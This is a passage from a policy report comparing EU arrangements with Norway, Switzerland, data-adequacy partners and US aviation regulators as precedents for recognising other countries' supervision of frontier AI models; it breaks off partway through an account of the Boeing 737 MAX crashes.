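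The Joint Committee will have to decide who exercises the Commission's powers in the three countries. It could give them to ESA, which would then need its own staff to test models. It could copy the financial arrangement, with the AI Office preparing a decision and ESA adopting it. Or it could let the Commission act directly, which would be the simplest option for developers but the hardest to reconcile with the two pillars. Copying the financial arrangement looks the most practical, because qualified model testers are scarce and a second team at ESA would mostly repeat the AI Office's work.

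Whether Norway incorporates the Act may not matter much to a big American developer, which already has to comply because it sells in the EU and presumably offers the same model in Norway. It would matter more to a developer based in Norway, or for a model available only there. Norway would also take on the Act's gaps. A laboratory in Oslo would get the same exemption for research before release as one in Paris.

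### Common rules do not guarantee market access

Applying EU rules faithfully does not protect Norway and Iceland from EU trade barriers. In November 2025, the Commission imposed safeguard measures, which are temporary limits on imports, on ferro-alloys used in steelmaking, including products from the EEA countries. According to the minutes of the EEA Council (2026), where ministers from both sides meet, Iceland's foreign minister Þorgerður Katrín Gunnarsdóttir said this was the first time the Commission had used the safeguard clause to suspend rights under the EEA Agreement. She added that Icelandic producers follow the same regulations as their EU competitors.

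Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis replied that the agreement permits safeguards. The three countries share the EU's internal market, he said, but not its trade policy. He added that the Commission had tried to limit the effect on them and had exempted them from its steel measures.

He was probably right about the law, but the Icelandic complaint is still serious. Governments accept EU rules largely in exchange for predictable access, and each exception makes that exchange less attractive. Any country considering a similar agreement on AI would want to know in advance when the EU could restrict its companies even if they comply.

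### Switzerland: one assessment for two markets

Swiss voters rejected the EEA in 1992, and the government negotiated separate agreements with the EU instead. One of these, the mutual recognition agreement, entered into force on 1 June 2002 and covers 20 product sectors, including machinery, lifts and medical devices. These sectors account for 76% of Swiss industrial exports to the EU, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026).

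The agreement goes further than many mutual recognition agreements because it rests on similar rules. *MRA Switzerland*, from the Swiss economics ministry (SECO), explains that the two sides treat their technical regulations as equivalent in most of the sectors. A recognised Swiss body can assess a machine under Swiss rules, and the manufacturer can then sell it in Germany without a second assessment. The rules differ for hot-water boilers and prepackaged goods, so exports of these have to meet the EU's requirements, though a Swiss body can still do the checking.

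The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, gives the example of a medium-sized machine-tool maker that sells only about a fifth of its output at home. The company needs one assessment for all of Europe. Unlike an American competitor, it does not have to appoint an importer or representative in the EU or put that importer's or representative's contact details on every machine.

For the agreement to work, Switzerland had to keep its product law close to the EU's, and for years it did so on its own initiative. The agreement did not oblige either side to keep it up to date. A Joint Committee of Swiss and EU representatives could revise the list of recognised rules, but only if both sides agreed. Each time the EU replaced a product law, Switzerland therefore needed the EU's cooperation to keep the corresponding chapter working.

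### How the EU let a chapter lapse

By the 2010s the EU had grown unhappy with its many Swiss agreements. It wanted a common way to update them, settle disputes and ensure that both sides interpreted the rules the same way. The two sides negotiated a single framework covering the main market agreements, but the Swiss government broke off the talks in May 2021. The EU has refused to update the mutual recognition agreement since then.

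The medical device sector was the first to suffer. A new EU regulation on medical devices began to apply on the day the talks ended, but the treaty's chapter on them still referred to the old law. Without an update, Swiss manufacturers lost most of the chapter's benefits. The EU could cause this loss just by withholding its consent to an update, without terminating the treaty or accusing Switzerland of breaking it.

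Swiss firms now faced the costs that the agreement had spared them. They had to appoint a representative in the EU, change their labels and rely on EU bodies for certificates. The Federal Council says the same costs would be likely if the machinery chapter lapsed, and warns that they would fall most heavily on specialised companies competing with larger EU firms. It does not estimate the total. A large manufacturer with a German subsidiary could probably have adapted quite easily, while a small one might have had to hire an outside firm.

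The harm to safety is harder to measure and may well matter more. There are around half a million types of medical device, and regulators share information to find the dangerous ones quickly. Since 2021 Switzerland has not taken part in the EU's joint market surveillance of these devices, and the Federal Council says this makes it harder for Swiss authorities to get the information they need. EU authorities presumably lose information too, since Swiss hospitals also find faulty devices. To avoid this mistake in an AI agreement, a government that suspends recognition to put pressure on its partner should keep exchanging incident reports.

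The EU's pressure went beyond products. According to the Swiss foreign ministry's (FDFA) *Content of the package Switzerland-EU (Bilaterals III)*, the EU denied Switzerland association with its main research and education programmes after the talks ended. This gave the EU additional leverage through Swiss universities, which had no say in the institutional dispute.

The two sides returned to negotiations in March 2024 and reached a deal that December. Switzerland accepted much of what it had refused three years earlier, including a duty to keep up with EU law. The lapse of the medical devices chapter probably contributed, but nobody can say how much, because the Swiss government also wanted an electricity agreement, access to research programmes and stable relations at a time of war in Europe.

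### What the 2026 package changes

Switzerland and the EU signed the resulting package on 2 March 2026. The package gives each market agreement its own institutional rules, whereas the abandoned framework would have applied one set to all of them. Those for the mutual recognition agreement are in the Council of the European Union's *Institutional Protocol to the Agreement* (2026).

Its main innovation is dynamic alignment. When the EU drafts a law in a field the agreement covers, the Commission must consult Swiss experts in the same way as experts from member states. Once the EU adopts the law, the Joint Committee has to add it to the agreement as quickly as possible. If that step needs constitutional approval in Switzerland, the Swiss have up to two years, or three if there is a referendum. In the meantime the change applies provisionally, unless Switzerland explains why it cannot.

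The Swiss Federal Council's *Institutional elements* (2026) distinguishes two methods of aligning Swiss law with EU law. Under the integration method, an EU act that is precise enough applies directly in Switzerland. Under the equivalence method, which the mutual recognition agreement uses, Switzerland writes its own law, which does not have to copy the EU text but has to achieve the same result. This leaves room for Swiss legal traditions, but two governments can disagree in good faith about whether different wording leads to the same result.

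Such a disagreement goes first to the Joint Committee. If the committee does not resolve it within three months, either side can take it to an arbitral tribunal with equal numbers of Swiss and EU arbitrators and a jointly appointed chair. When the case depends on the meaning of EU law, the tribunal must ask the EU Court of Justice, whose answer binds it.

The Swiss government stresses that the Court of Justice never decides a dispute, which is formally correct. The tribunal decides whether it needs to ask the Court for an interpretation, and it must then apply that interpretation to the facts itself. But if the two sides disagree only about what an EU regulation requires, the Court's answer will largely settle the dispute, so a partner state that adopts identical rules cannot keep complete control over their meaning.

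Switzerland can still refuse a new EU act. If the tribunal finds that this breaks the agreement and Switzerland does not comply, the EU may take "compensatory measures". These must be proportionate and take effect no earlier than three months after notice. Switzerland can ask the tribunal to review them and to suspend them until it rules. The Federal Council gives a fictional example in which Switzerland lets helicopter pilots fly until 65 while the EU stops them at 60. If Switzerland lost the case and kept its rule, the EU could stop recognising Swiss helicopter licences, but it could not retaliate by excluding Swiss researchers.

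Compared with 2021, the EU gains a duty to update that it can enforce, and Switzerland gains protection against pressure in unrelated fields. The EU may still retaliate under a different market agreement, so a dispute about machinery could affect air transport.

### Sharing supervision

The package would bring Switzerland back into EU market surveillance. Under the Council of the European Union's *Amending Protocol to the Agreement* (2026), Switzerland would also become an observer in two EU groups on medical devices, able to contribute to discussions but not vote. It would pay for the EU agencies and information systems it uses in proportion to the size of its economy, plus a 4% fee on that sum.

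Swiss and EU authorities would each keep supervising their own territory. Switzerland has no equivalent of the EFTA Surveillance Authority (ESA), so the EU has to rely more on Swiss officials than on Norwegian ones. In return, the EU can monitor how Switzerland applies the agreement and raise failures in the Joint Committee. The Commission could investigate a Swiss company itself only if the agreement specifically gave it that power.

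The rules on laboratories are more detailed, and they would suit organisations that evaluate AI models fairly well. Either side can propose a body for recognition, and the other has 60 days to object. In exceptional cases, a party can contest the competence of a body it has already recognised. If a body loses its recognition, the certificates it has already issued normally remain valid unless the responsible authority limits or cancels them. That is reasonable for a pacemaker, but a certificate for an AI model would need to expire sooner because the developer may change the model every few weeks.

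### The package is not yet in force

MedTech Europe notes that the old framework stays unchanged until both sides ratify the package. The medical devices problem has now lasted more than five years.

The European Parliament consented to the agreements with Switzerland on 25 November 2026 by 584 votes to 13, with 60 abstentions, according to Libnanews' *EU–Switzerland*. The Council still has to conclude them.

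Switzerland is at an earlier stage. In the autumn the upper house of parliament voted 29 to 15 to take up the package (Swissinfo, *Swiss Senate gives clear backing to EU treaty package*), then approved it by a clear margin (Blunschi, 2026, *Ständerat bleibt bei Bilateralen III auf Kurs*). The lower house will consider it next. The package includes 94 EU laws. By the government's count, reported in Swissinfo's *Swiss government hands over EU treaty package to parliament*, it requires changes to 36 existing Swiss laws, 15 of them substantial.

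The two houses must also agree on the kind of referendum. The government wants to require only a simple majority of voters. The upper house voted 23 to 17 to also require a majority of the cantons, the Swiss states. In practice the package would then need about 55% of the vote, according to Blick's *EU-Debatte*, because small rural cantons count as much as big cities. Supporters of the requirement argue, in cash.ch's *EU-Paket soll laut Ständerat Volk und Ständen vorgelegt werden*, that treaties this important need the backing of the cantons. Opponents of the requirement call it a trick to defeat the package. In November two committees of the lower house took opposite positions on it. Bloomberg's *Swiss-EU Deal Needs Change of Constitution, Bern Lawmakers Say* puts the popular vote in 2027 or 2028.

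### Swiss plans for AI

In February 2025 the Swiss government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI instead of copying the AI Act. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. The government plans to change Swiss law where the convention requires it, mostly sector by sector, and has asked its officials to prepare draft legislation for consultation by the end of 2026.

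The convention requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when people use AI. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Governments have more freedom in how they deal with other companies, and they may exempt activities that protect national security. The convention contains no compute threshold and does not require frontier developers to submit Model Reports. A country could therefore comply with it while requiring much less of OpenAI or Google than the EU does.

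The 2026 package does not include a chapter on AI either. Its changes to the mutual recognition agreement cover medical devices, boilers, measuring instruments, prepackaged goods and medicines. The Joint Committee could add an AI chapter later if either side proposed one, but it acts by consensus. The EU would be entitled to ask which Swiss law was equivalent to the AI Act, and Switzerland currently has none.

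The two sides could let Swiss bodies test AI products against the EU's requirements, as they did for boilers. Otherwise, a Swiss manufacturer whose medical scanner contains AI might have a Swiss certificate for the scanner and still need an EU body to assess the AI component. Like an Article 39 agreement, an AI chapter of this kind would not cover general-purpose models.

Dynamic alignment could also raise the question sooner than either side wants. If the EU changes its AI rules for machinery, it may argue that the new rules belong to a field the agreement already covers. Switzerland could answer that the EU cannot widen the agreement's scope alone, and the tribunal might have to decide.

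### Why accept rules without a vote?

| | EEA: Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein | Swiss mutual recognition under the 2026 package |
|---|---|---|
| What the partner adopts | The EU act, with agreed adaptations | Swiss rules that achieve the same result |
| Who decides | The Joint Committee by consensus, then national parliaments where necessary | The Joint Committee by consensus, then parliament and voters where necessary |
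| Time for constitutional approval | Six months, which some decisions exceed | Two years, or three with a referendum |
| Who supervises | ESA, which is independent of the three governments | Swiss authorities, with monitoring by the EU |
| Who settles disputes over EU law | The EFTA Court, in cases that ESA brings | A tribunal, which the EU Court's interpretation binds |
| What refusal can cost | Suspension of the affected part of the agreement | Proportionate measures under any of the market agreements |

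Under both arrangements, the partner state can give its views while the EU drafts a law and can formally refuse the law afterwards, but it has no vote on whether the EU adopts it. Heidi Z'graggen, a member of the Swiss upper house, objected that Switzerland would take on the duties and rules without a member state's right to decide on them. Her colleague Hannes Germann asked what sovereign country hands over parts of its legislation "and then pays for it as well", quoted in Swissinfo's *Swiss senators flex muscles over EU treaty package*.

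Adopting EU rules does limit Switzerland's independence, but refusing them would preserve less of it than it seems. More than half of Swiss goods exports go to the EU, according to Bloomberg, and exporters must follow EU product rules to sell there, whatever parliament in Bern decides. If Switzerland adopts equivalent rules, it gives up some freedom to set different ones at home, though many of its firms would not have used that freedom anyway. In return, those firms avoid a second assessment, and the EU consults Swiss experts before it writes the next law. Foreign minister Ignazio Cassis told the upper house that Switzerland needs markets to keep its economic strength.

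The same reasoning applies to Norway, which has gone further by accepting an outside supervisor. It also pays more, and together with Iceland and Liechtenstein is contributing €3.268 billion to poorer EU countries for 2021 to 2028. The three countries take part in 15 EU programmes and 19 agencies.

Access to the EU market can evidently persuade a rich, independent-minded country to accept many EU rules. But this influence depends on exporters who would have to follow the rules anyway, and it took decades of close trade to build up. Neither Norway nor Switzerland has had to restrain a leading frontier developer of its own, so strict rules on the most capable models would mainly bind foreign companies. That makes this part of EU law unusually easy for them to accept, but Switzerland has still decided against copying it.

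## Personal data: EU findings that another country's protection is adequate

The EU has also changed the law of countries more distant than Norway and Switzerland, by controlling what its companies may send there. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law, lets companies send personal data out of the EU only under conditions meant to keep it protected at its destination. The European Commission's equivalence decisions for personal data are called adequacy decisions. With one in place for Japan, a German retailer can send customer records to Tokyo as easily as to Paris. According to the Commission's *Adequacy decisions*, data from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein can flow just as freely to countries with an adequacy decision.

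Luxembourg's data protection regulator, the CNPD, lists more than a dozen countries and territories with an EU adequacy decision, including Argentina, Israel and the Isle of Man. Some decisions cover only part of an economy. Canada's covers recipients subject to a particular Canadian privacy law, and the United States' covers only companies certified under a special framework.

### What the Commission assesses

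Article 45 of the GDPR, reproduced in *Transfers of personal data to third countries or international organisations*, requires the Commission to consider the country's privacy rules, how the authorities apply them, and the laws that let police and intelligence services read personal data. The Commission must also consider whether people can enforce their rights in court, whether the country has an independent supervisory authority with adequate powers, and which international commitments the country has made.

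EU legislation never defined "adequate" protection, so the Court of Justice of the European Union did in *Schrems (Judgment)* (2015). It held that another country must provide protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though it can use different means if they work in practice. The Court also held that judges should review adequacy findings strictly, because privacy is a fundamental right and a wrong finding could affect a great many people.

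The University of Groningen's *Adequacy decisions* lists four steps in the procedure. The Commission proposes a decision, the European Data Protection Board (the joint body of the national regulators) gives an opinion, representatives of the member states approve the draft, and the Commission adopts it. The procedure requires neither the European Parliament's consent nor the partner state's signature.

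The Commission must review each decision at least every four years and monitor the country in between. If protection is no longer adequate, the Commission must repeal, amend or suspend the decision as far as necessary, and consult the other government about fixing the problem. In urgent cases, the change can apply immediately.

National regulators must respect an adequacy decision while it is in force. But anyone whose data may leave the EU can complain to a regulator, and the complaint can go through a national court to the Court of Justice, which can invalidate the decision. One person's complaint can therefore end an arrangement that the Commission, the member states and the partner government all want to keep.

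### Sending data without a decision

Without an adequacy decision, a company can still send data abroad, but it has to do much of the assessment that the Commission would otherwise do. It can use standard contractual clauses, a Commission template in which the recipient promises to protect the data to EU standards. The contract does not bind the recipient's government, which is not a party to it.

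The Court of Justice of the European Union (2020) ruled that the sender must check, case by case, whether the destination country's law allows the recipient to keep its promises. If it does not, the sender must add safeguards, such as encryption that the recipient cannot undo. If no safeguard is good enough, the sender must stop transferring the data, and the regulator must intervene if it doesn't.

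Few small exporters can assess another country's surveillance law, and large ones can be fined heavily for getting it wrong. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States under standard contractual clauses. An adequacy decision removes the need for this assessment and most of this risk, so foreign governments will make concessions to get one.

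### Safe Harbour (2000 to 2015)

The United States has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR. In 2000 the Commission accepted a substitute called Safe Harbour. An American company could publicly promise to follow a set of privacy principles and certify its own compliance to the US Department of Commerce. If it broke the promise, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could act against it.

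Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to servers in the United States, where law and practice did not protect it adequately. The Irish regulator refused to investigate, so Schrems went to court in Ireland. The judges referred the case to the Court of Justice, which annulled the Safe Harbour decision in October 2015.

The decisive problem was the American government's access to the data. The Safe Harbour principles bound only the companies that had signed up, and American national security and law enforcement requirements overrode them in any conflict. The Commission had made no finding that US law limited this access or that Europeans could challenge it. The FTC could not hear such challenges because it dealt only with commercial disputes.

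The Court ruled that the Commission had never shown American surveillance law to be adequate, which is narrower than ruling that the law was inadequate. It did not need to examine the privacy principles. But it also said that a law giving authorities general access to the content of people's communications compromises the essence of the right to privacy, so both governments could see that the next arrangement would have to deal with such access.

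### Privacy Shield (2016 to 2020)

The replacement, Privacy Shield, kept self-certification and added assurances about surveillance. This time the Commission assessed American surveillance law at length. It relied on PPD-28, a presidential directive that limited how intelligence agencies could use intercepted communications. The US government also created an Ombudsperson in the State Department to handle complaints from Europeans.

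Schrems's complaint against Facebook reached the Court of Justice again, and in July 2020 the Court annulled Privacy Shield too, after examining the American rules, including Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 authorises programmes that collect foreigners' communications. A special American court approved these programmes annually but did not check whether the agencies had properly targeted each individual. The Court of Justice found that Section 702 set no limits on the power to run such programmes and gave no guarantees to the foreigners they might target.

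Executive Order 12333 allowed agencies to access data on its way to the United States without court review. PPD-28 applied to both kinds of surveillance, but it permitted some bulk collection, and the US government conceded that the directive gave people no rights they could enforce in court.

The Ombudsperson did not make up for this. The Secretary of State appointed the Ombudsperson, who reported to the Secretary and had no particular protection against dismissal. The Commission's decision also did not show that the Ombudsperson could issue binding orders to the intelligence agencies. The Court wanted a body much closer to an independent tribunal.

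The annulment took effect at once, and companies that had relied on Privacy Shield had to find another legal basis for their transfers.

### The Data Privacy Framework and the Latombe case

In October 2022 President Biden signed Executive Order 14086, which responds to the second judgment almost point by point. It requires surveillance to be necessary and proportionate to listed objectives. A European can complain to an official in the intelligence community and then ask a new Data Protection Review Court to review the answer. The court's rulings bind the agencies. The Commission adopted a third adequacy decision, for the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023.

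Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the Data Privacy Framework that year. He also sits on the board of the French data protection authority, but he sued in a personal capacity (Allioui, 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*). The General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, dismissed his case on 3 September 2025.

Latombe appealed on 31 October, and his four grounds, summarised in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025), show where the framework is most exposed:

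- The General Court accepted the rules for appointing and dismissing the judges of the Review Court. Latombe says these do not make it independent.
- It held that the safeguards in the text creating the Review Court matter more than the kind of text it is. Latombe replies that a tribunal must be established by law.
- It held that bulk collection needs only judicial review afterwards. Latombe wants an independent authority to approve it beforehand.
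- It saw no breach in the president's power to update the objectives of bulk collection in secret, and Latombe does.

The second ground probably matters most for other agreements. The American concessions rest on an executive order and an Attorney General regulation, and a later administration could change both without Congress's approval.

Microsoft obtained permission to support the Commission in defending the framework on appeal, according to Grande (2026) in *Microsoft Joins Fight To Preserve EU-US Data Transfer Pact*. Schrems considers Latombe's case narrow and thinks a broader one might succeed, ServerNews reported in *Microsoft поможет Еврокомиссии отстоять механизм передачи данных из ЕС в США*.

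A broader case could cite *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the US Supreme Court held on 29 June 2026 that the president may dismiss members of the FTC, which still enforces the promises that certified companies make. Mondaq's *Adekvansbeslutet för dataöverföringar mellan EU och USA utmanas* reports that noyb, Schrems's organisation, responded by asking the Commission to repeal the adequacy decision and announcing a legal challenge. Its objection concerns the independence of the regulator that supervises companies, whereas the two annulments concerned intelligence agencies.

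Latombe's case may not settle that question. According to Mondaq, the General Court judged American protection as it stood when the Commission adopted its decision in 2023. In the first Schrems case, which came from a national court, the Court of Justice said that judges must also consider later events. A new case from a national court could therefore require judges to consider the FTC's position.

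In November 2026, the American and European officials who oversee the framework said that the *Slaughter* ruling did not threaten it (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). They had little choice but to say so in public, but they may still be right, because a partner's regulator does not have to be identical to a European one and the FTC can still sue a company that breaks its promises. However, the Court of Justice has already rejected two American arrangements that the Commission had approved, and it would be rash to assume that it will accept this one.

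### Japan: recognition in both directions

The EU and Japan recognised each other's data protection in January 2019, each by its own decision. Japan's decision lets Japanese companies send data to Europe more easily. The EU's decision, 2019/419, is the earliest of the four GDPR decisions listed in *Transfers on the basis of an adequacy decision*, by the Office for Personal Data Protection of the Slovak Republic.

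Japan's privacy law differed from the GDPR in several places. The Japanese regulator issued supplementary rules for data arriving from the EU instead of rewriting the law. Both the regulator and the Japanese courts can enforce these rules. They require Japanese companies to treat information about a European's sexual orientation or trade union membership as sensitive, and they set stricter conditions for passing European data on to another country. At first, they also gave Europeans access to records that a company planned to delete within six months, a right that Japanese customers did not have.

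Japan later removed the six-month exception for everybody, so a protection it had first written for foreigners became part of its general law. The EU was not solely responsible, because Japan was revising the law anyway.

The Japanese government also gave the Commission written assurances about how its police and security services use personal data. The Court of Justice has never ruled on whether these assurances are sufficient. The arrangement has drawn far less controversy than the American one, though a complaint like Schrems's about transfers to Japan could presumably test it in the same way.

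### The United Kingdom: an expiry date

The UK began with rules almost identical to the EU's and has gradually moved away from them since Brexit. The Commission anticipated this and set its 2021 adequacy decision to expire after four years unless extended. As that date approached, the UK Parliament was still working on a new data law, so the Commission extended the decision by six months to assess the final text.

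The European Commission renewed its finding for the UK on 19 December 2025 in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2574* (2025), accepting some real differences between British and EU law. British organisations can now use personal data for certain listed purposes, such as preventing crime or responding to an emergency, without weighing each use against the person's interests. The Commission accepted this because the list is closed and does not cover commercial purposes. It also accepted that British law now refers to rights under the European Convention on Human Rights instead of EU fundamental rights.

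After changes to UK law, the Commission's new decision also covers data used for British immigration control, which the earlier decision had excluded. The new decision runs until 27 December 2031, with a review after four years, according to EUbusiness' *EU renews free personal data flow with UK*.

An expiry date gives the Commission leverage that a review clause does not. To end an open-ended decision, the Commission must publicly find that a friendly government's protection has become inadequate. It can end a decision that has an expiry date by not renewing it, much as the EU let the Swiss chapter on medical devices lapse. The UK has no duty to keep its law in line with EU law as it changes, but its ministers must still consider how the Commission will view a reform.

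The renewal also reached the EEA countries far faster than the Data Governance Act had. The EEA Joint Committee (2026) added the renewal to the EEA Agreement on 30 April, just over four months after the Commission's decision.

### Canada: a treaty that the Court stopped

A treaty can face uncertainty too. In 2014, the EU and Canada signed an agreement on airline passenger records, which Canada wanted for fighting terrorism and serious crime. The agreement needed the European Parliament's consent, but Parliament voted 383 to 271 to ask the Court of Justice about it first, according to PILA's *CJEU finds data transfer agreement between Canada and the EU incompatible* (2017).

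In Opinion 1/15, delivered in July 2017, the Court found that the EU could not conclude the agreement with Canada as it stood. It did not object to the central idea that Canada could receive data on every air passenger and analyse it automatically before they landed (press release, *The Court declares that the agreement envisaged between the European Union and Canada*, 2017).

The Court objected that Canada could keep records for five years on people who had left the country and had never aroused suspicion, and that it could receive information on religion or health without a specific justification. The Court also required a judge or independent body to approve most uses of the data during a passenger's stay, and an independent authority to supervise the whole system. It allowed Canada to share the data with another government only if that country had an equivalent agreement with the EU or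 was covered by a suitable Commission decision.

Kuner (2017), in *Data Protection, Data Transfers, and International Agreements*, called this the Court's most significant ruling on international data protection since the first Schrems judgment. The Court had never tested a draft international agreement against the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The ruling showed that the Commission cannot avoid the Charter's requirements by choosing a treaty instead of an adequacy decision.

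Asking the Court early at least limits the disruption if it rules against an agreement. The Court annulled Safe Harbour after fifteen years, when many companies depended on it. The parties to an agreement on AI incident reports would likewise need to decide in advance how long each side could keep the reports and whether a partner could pass them to its intelligence services.

### What the EU gets from the bargain

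By negotiating over these decisions, the EU has won concessions from Japan and even the United States that it could not have ordered. The United States set up a tribunal through which foreigners can complain about its intelligence agencies, a remarkable step for a superpower to take for the sake of commercial data.

The Commission is much better at winning such concessions than at withdrawing recognition when they fail. In 2013 it found that American authorities were using European data beyond what national security strictly required, and that the people affected had no legal means of getting their data corrected or deleted. The first Schrems judgment cites these findings. Yet Safe Harbour stayed in force until the Court annulled it two years later. Ending it would have hurt European companies too, and the Commission had good commercial reasons to keep negotiating.

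### What an AI adequacy test would assess

The AI Act does not allow the Commission to declare a country's supervision of frontier models adequate. If the EU added this power, a developer supervised in a country with an adequacy finding could submit its home regulator's findings to the EU and skip most of the EU's own procedure.

EU recognition of another country's AI rules would benefit that country less than a finding that its data protection is adequate. The GDPR blocks exports of personal data unless the company has a legal basis for them, and an adequacy finding provides one. Foreign AI developers, however, can already sell in Europe by complying with the AI Act directly. The main attraction for the partner country might be political, because its own officials would supervise its own companies. Canada or Japan might change a law for that, but the present US government almost certainly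 would not.

The GDPR's criteria translate into AI terms fairly easily, though the Commission would have trouble applying several of them:

| What the Commission would examine | Is there an agreed yardstick? |
|---|---|
| Duties to evaluate models, report incidents and secure them against theft | Largely, in the AI Act and its Code of Practice |
| Rules on research and internal deployment | No, because the EU barely regulates these itself |
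| The supervisor's independence and legal powers | Partly, by analogy with data protection |
| The supervisor's technical ability | No |
| Whether evaluations find dangerous capabilities | No |
| How much remaining risk is acceptable | No |
| The government's power to keep results secret or override the rules | Very little |

A test of essential equivalence would compare the partner's rules with the EU's, so the partner would not have to fill gaps in the EU's rules. A country that did not regulate internal deployment could therefore pass.

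The Schrems judgments also require protection to work in practice. A judge can check whether someone got access to their file, or whether a court reviewed a surveillance order. It is much harder to establish whether a foreign institute would notice that a model could help build a biological weapon, because governments have no common standard for deciding which evaluations to trust.

In its Safe Harbour ruling, the Court accepted that a country may rely on companies to certify themselves, but only if its authorities can effectively detect and punish violations. An AI safety regime in which frontier developers mostly report on their own models would have difficulty meeting that condition until outsiders could verify the developers' claims.

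National security would cause at least as much difficulty as it did for personal data. A partner's intelligence agencies might test a model and classify the results, or order a developer not to report an incident abroad. The Commission would then have to judge the partner's system without seeing its most important findings. It could ask for written assurances, but the Court found these insufficient in the Privacy Shield case.

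A finding that another country's AI safety rules are adequate would probably face fewer lawsuits than one on personal data. Schrems could complain because Facebook had sent his own data abroad, but until a poorly supervised foreign laboratory causes an accident, it is hard to identify anyone whose rights it has infringed. Companies would welcome the stability, but the Commission would be left to check its own decision, and its record with Safe Harbour is not encouraging.

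Article 45 allows the Commission to recognise a single territory or sector within a country. Under an AI version, the Commission could recognise an American state that had suitable rules for frontier developers. The decision is unilateral, so the US federal government would not have to sign it. Congress could still override the state's law, and the state could not control what federal agencies did with a model.

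The Commission would also have to decide how long a finding should last. Four years between reviews is far too long when developers release new models every few months. Findings that expire after one year would suit the technology better, but few governments would rewrite their laws for recognition that might lapse a year later.

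## Aircraft: relying on another country's safety certificate

An adequacy decision covers a whole system of data protection, and the Commission may go four years without reviewing it. Aviation regulators accept each other's safety certificates one design at a time and can look more closely at any aircraft that worries them. They also judge whether a complicated machine is safe before its maker sells it, so their agreements are probably the closest precedent for frontier models. Even so, experienced regulators around the world accepted the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed within five months.

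### How the EU–US agreement works

The country where a company designs an aircraft is mainly responsible for certifying it, as Telegraph India's *Trump threatens 50% tariff on Canadian aircraft* explains. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore certifies a new Boeing, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies a new Airbus. Other countries then "validate" the certificate. They usually accept it but can ask for more data or refuse.

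The EU and the United States have had a treaty on aircraft safety certification since 1 May 2011, according to European Sources Online. Under its terms, set out in EASA's *Consolidated Version of the Agreement between the USA and the EU* (2025), each side accepts the other's findings that a design meets the required standards, but does not have to adopt the other's standards. One authority can also check a design against agreed standards on the other's behalf, so if EASA has an extra requirement for a Boeing aircraft, FAA engineers can verify that the aircraft meets it.

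The US and the EU needed little persuading, because Boeing and Airbus each sell heavily in the other's home market and a full second certification would take both companies time and money. Their agreement is more balanced than the Swiss agreement on product certificates, where the EU writes most of the rules.

How closely the second authority examines a design depends on novelty and risk. Under procedures published by the FAA (2018), officials class each application as "Basic" or "non-Basic". A Basic design change needs no application if it leaves the certificate unchanged. Other Basic projects go through a streamlined process. According to the training firm Sassofia (2026), EASA issues its own certificate in these cases based on the FAA's, without a technical review. For a non-Basic project, EASA itself examines parts of the design, and the authorities draw up a work plan that sets out how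 much EASA will examine.

The FAA and the European Commission co-chair a Bilateral Oversight Board, which runs the agreement by consensus. The board can amend the technical annexes and receives early notice of draft laws on either side. Below it, the FAA and EASA jointly lead a Certification Oversight Board of specialists. Each authority can take part in the other's internal audits, and Aviation Today (2017) describes a sampling system to check that both sides follow the procedures. Each must also give the other information about accidents on request and help the other get inspectors into factories.

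Either side can still act alone. Article 15 lets it take immediate measures to protect safety, as long as it notifies the other side within 15 days. If the two disagree about a set of findings and consultations fail, either can stop accepting those findings on 30 days' notice. Certificates issued before the suspension stay valid, so a regulator that discovers a defect in an aircraft already in service has to use Article 15.

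Both sides let manufacturers' authorised staff make some findings, and Article 4 of the treaty gives those findings the same validity as the authority's own. When EASA accepts an American certificate, it may therefore be accepting the judgment of a Boeing employee.

### The software on the 737 MAX

No aviation authority employs enough engineers to check every part of an airliner. The FAA had authorised a unit inside Boeing to do much of this checking, and its engineers made findings for the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries.

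The MAX, which the FAA approved in 2017, updated an aircraft from the 1960s. Its bigger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The FAA (2021) later faulted MCAS for relying on one sensor and for being able to repeat its command each time it reset. A single broken sensor could make the software push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots fought to raise it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

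Boeing made the MCAS software considerably more powerful during development, and key FAA certification engineers did not learn of the change. Foreign authorities were in a worse position because they relied on Boeing and the FAA for most of what they knew. An international panel found that Boeing did not adequately brief regulators about the system, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). The panel also found that the certification documents never evaluated MCAS as one complete function, Reuters reported. A European engineer reading those documents would have had trouble working out what the software could do.

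EASA also validated the MAX in 2017. It did some checks of its own, but it started from the FAA's conclusions, and the FAA had started from Boeing's.

The streamlined procedures cannot explain this failure, because the two authorities signed them in September 2017, after the FAA had approved the aircraft. But they do show that the authorities were coming to rely on each other more. On 7 March 2019, three days before the second MAX crash, the Bilateral Oversight Board confirmed that both authorities had reduced their involvement in certain Basic projects. AviTrader's *Aerospace Pact Lowers Fees on U.S. Companies* (2019) presented the Board's decisions as a saving for American industry.

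### Two crashes, and who acted first

The first crash, of a Lion Air flight near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killed 189 people. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling a runaway stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS moved, but the aircraft kept flying (FAA, *Joint Authorities Technical Review*, 2019). In December an internal FAA analysis, made public only a year later, estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. A duty to share accident data on request is not much help when the other country does not know there is a document to request.

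On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. Regulators then acted in almost the reverse of the order that the system would suggest:

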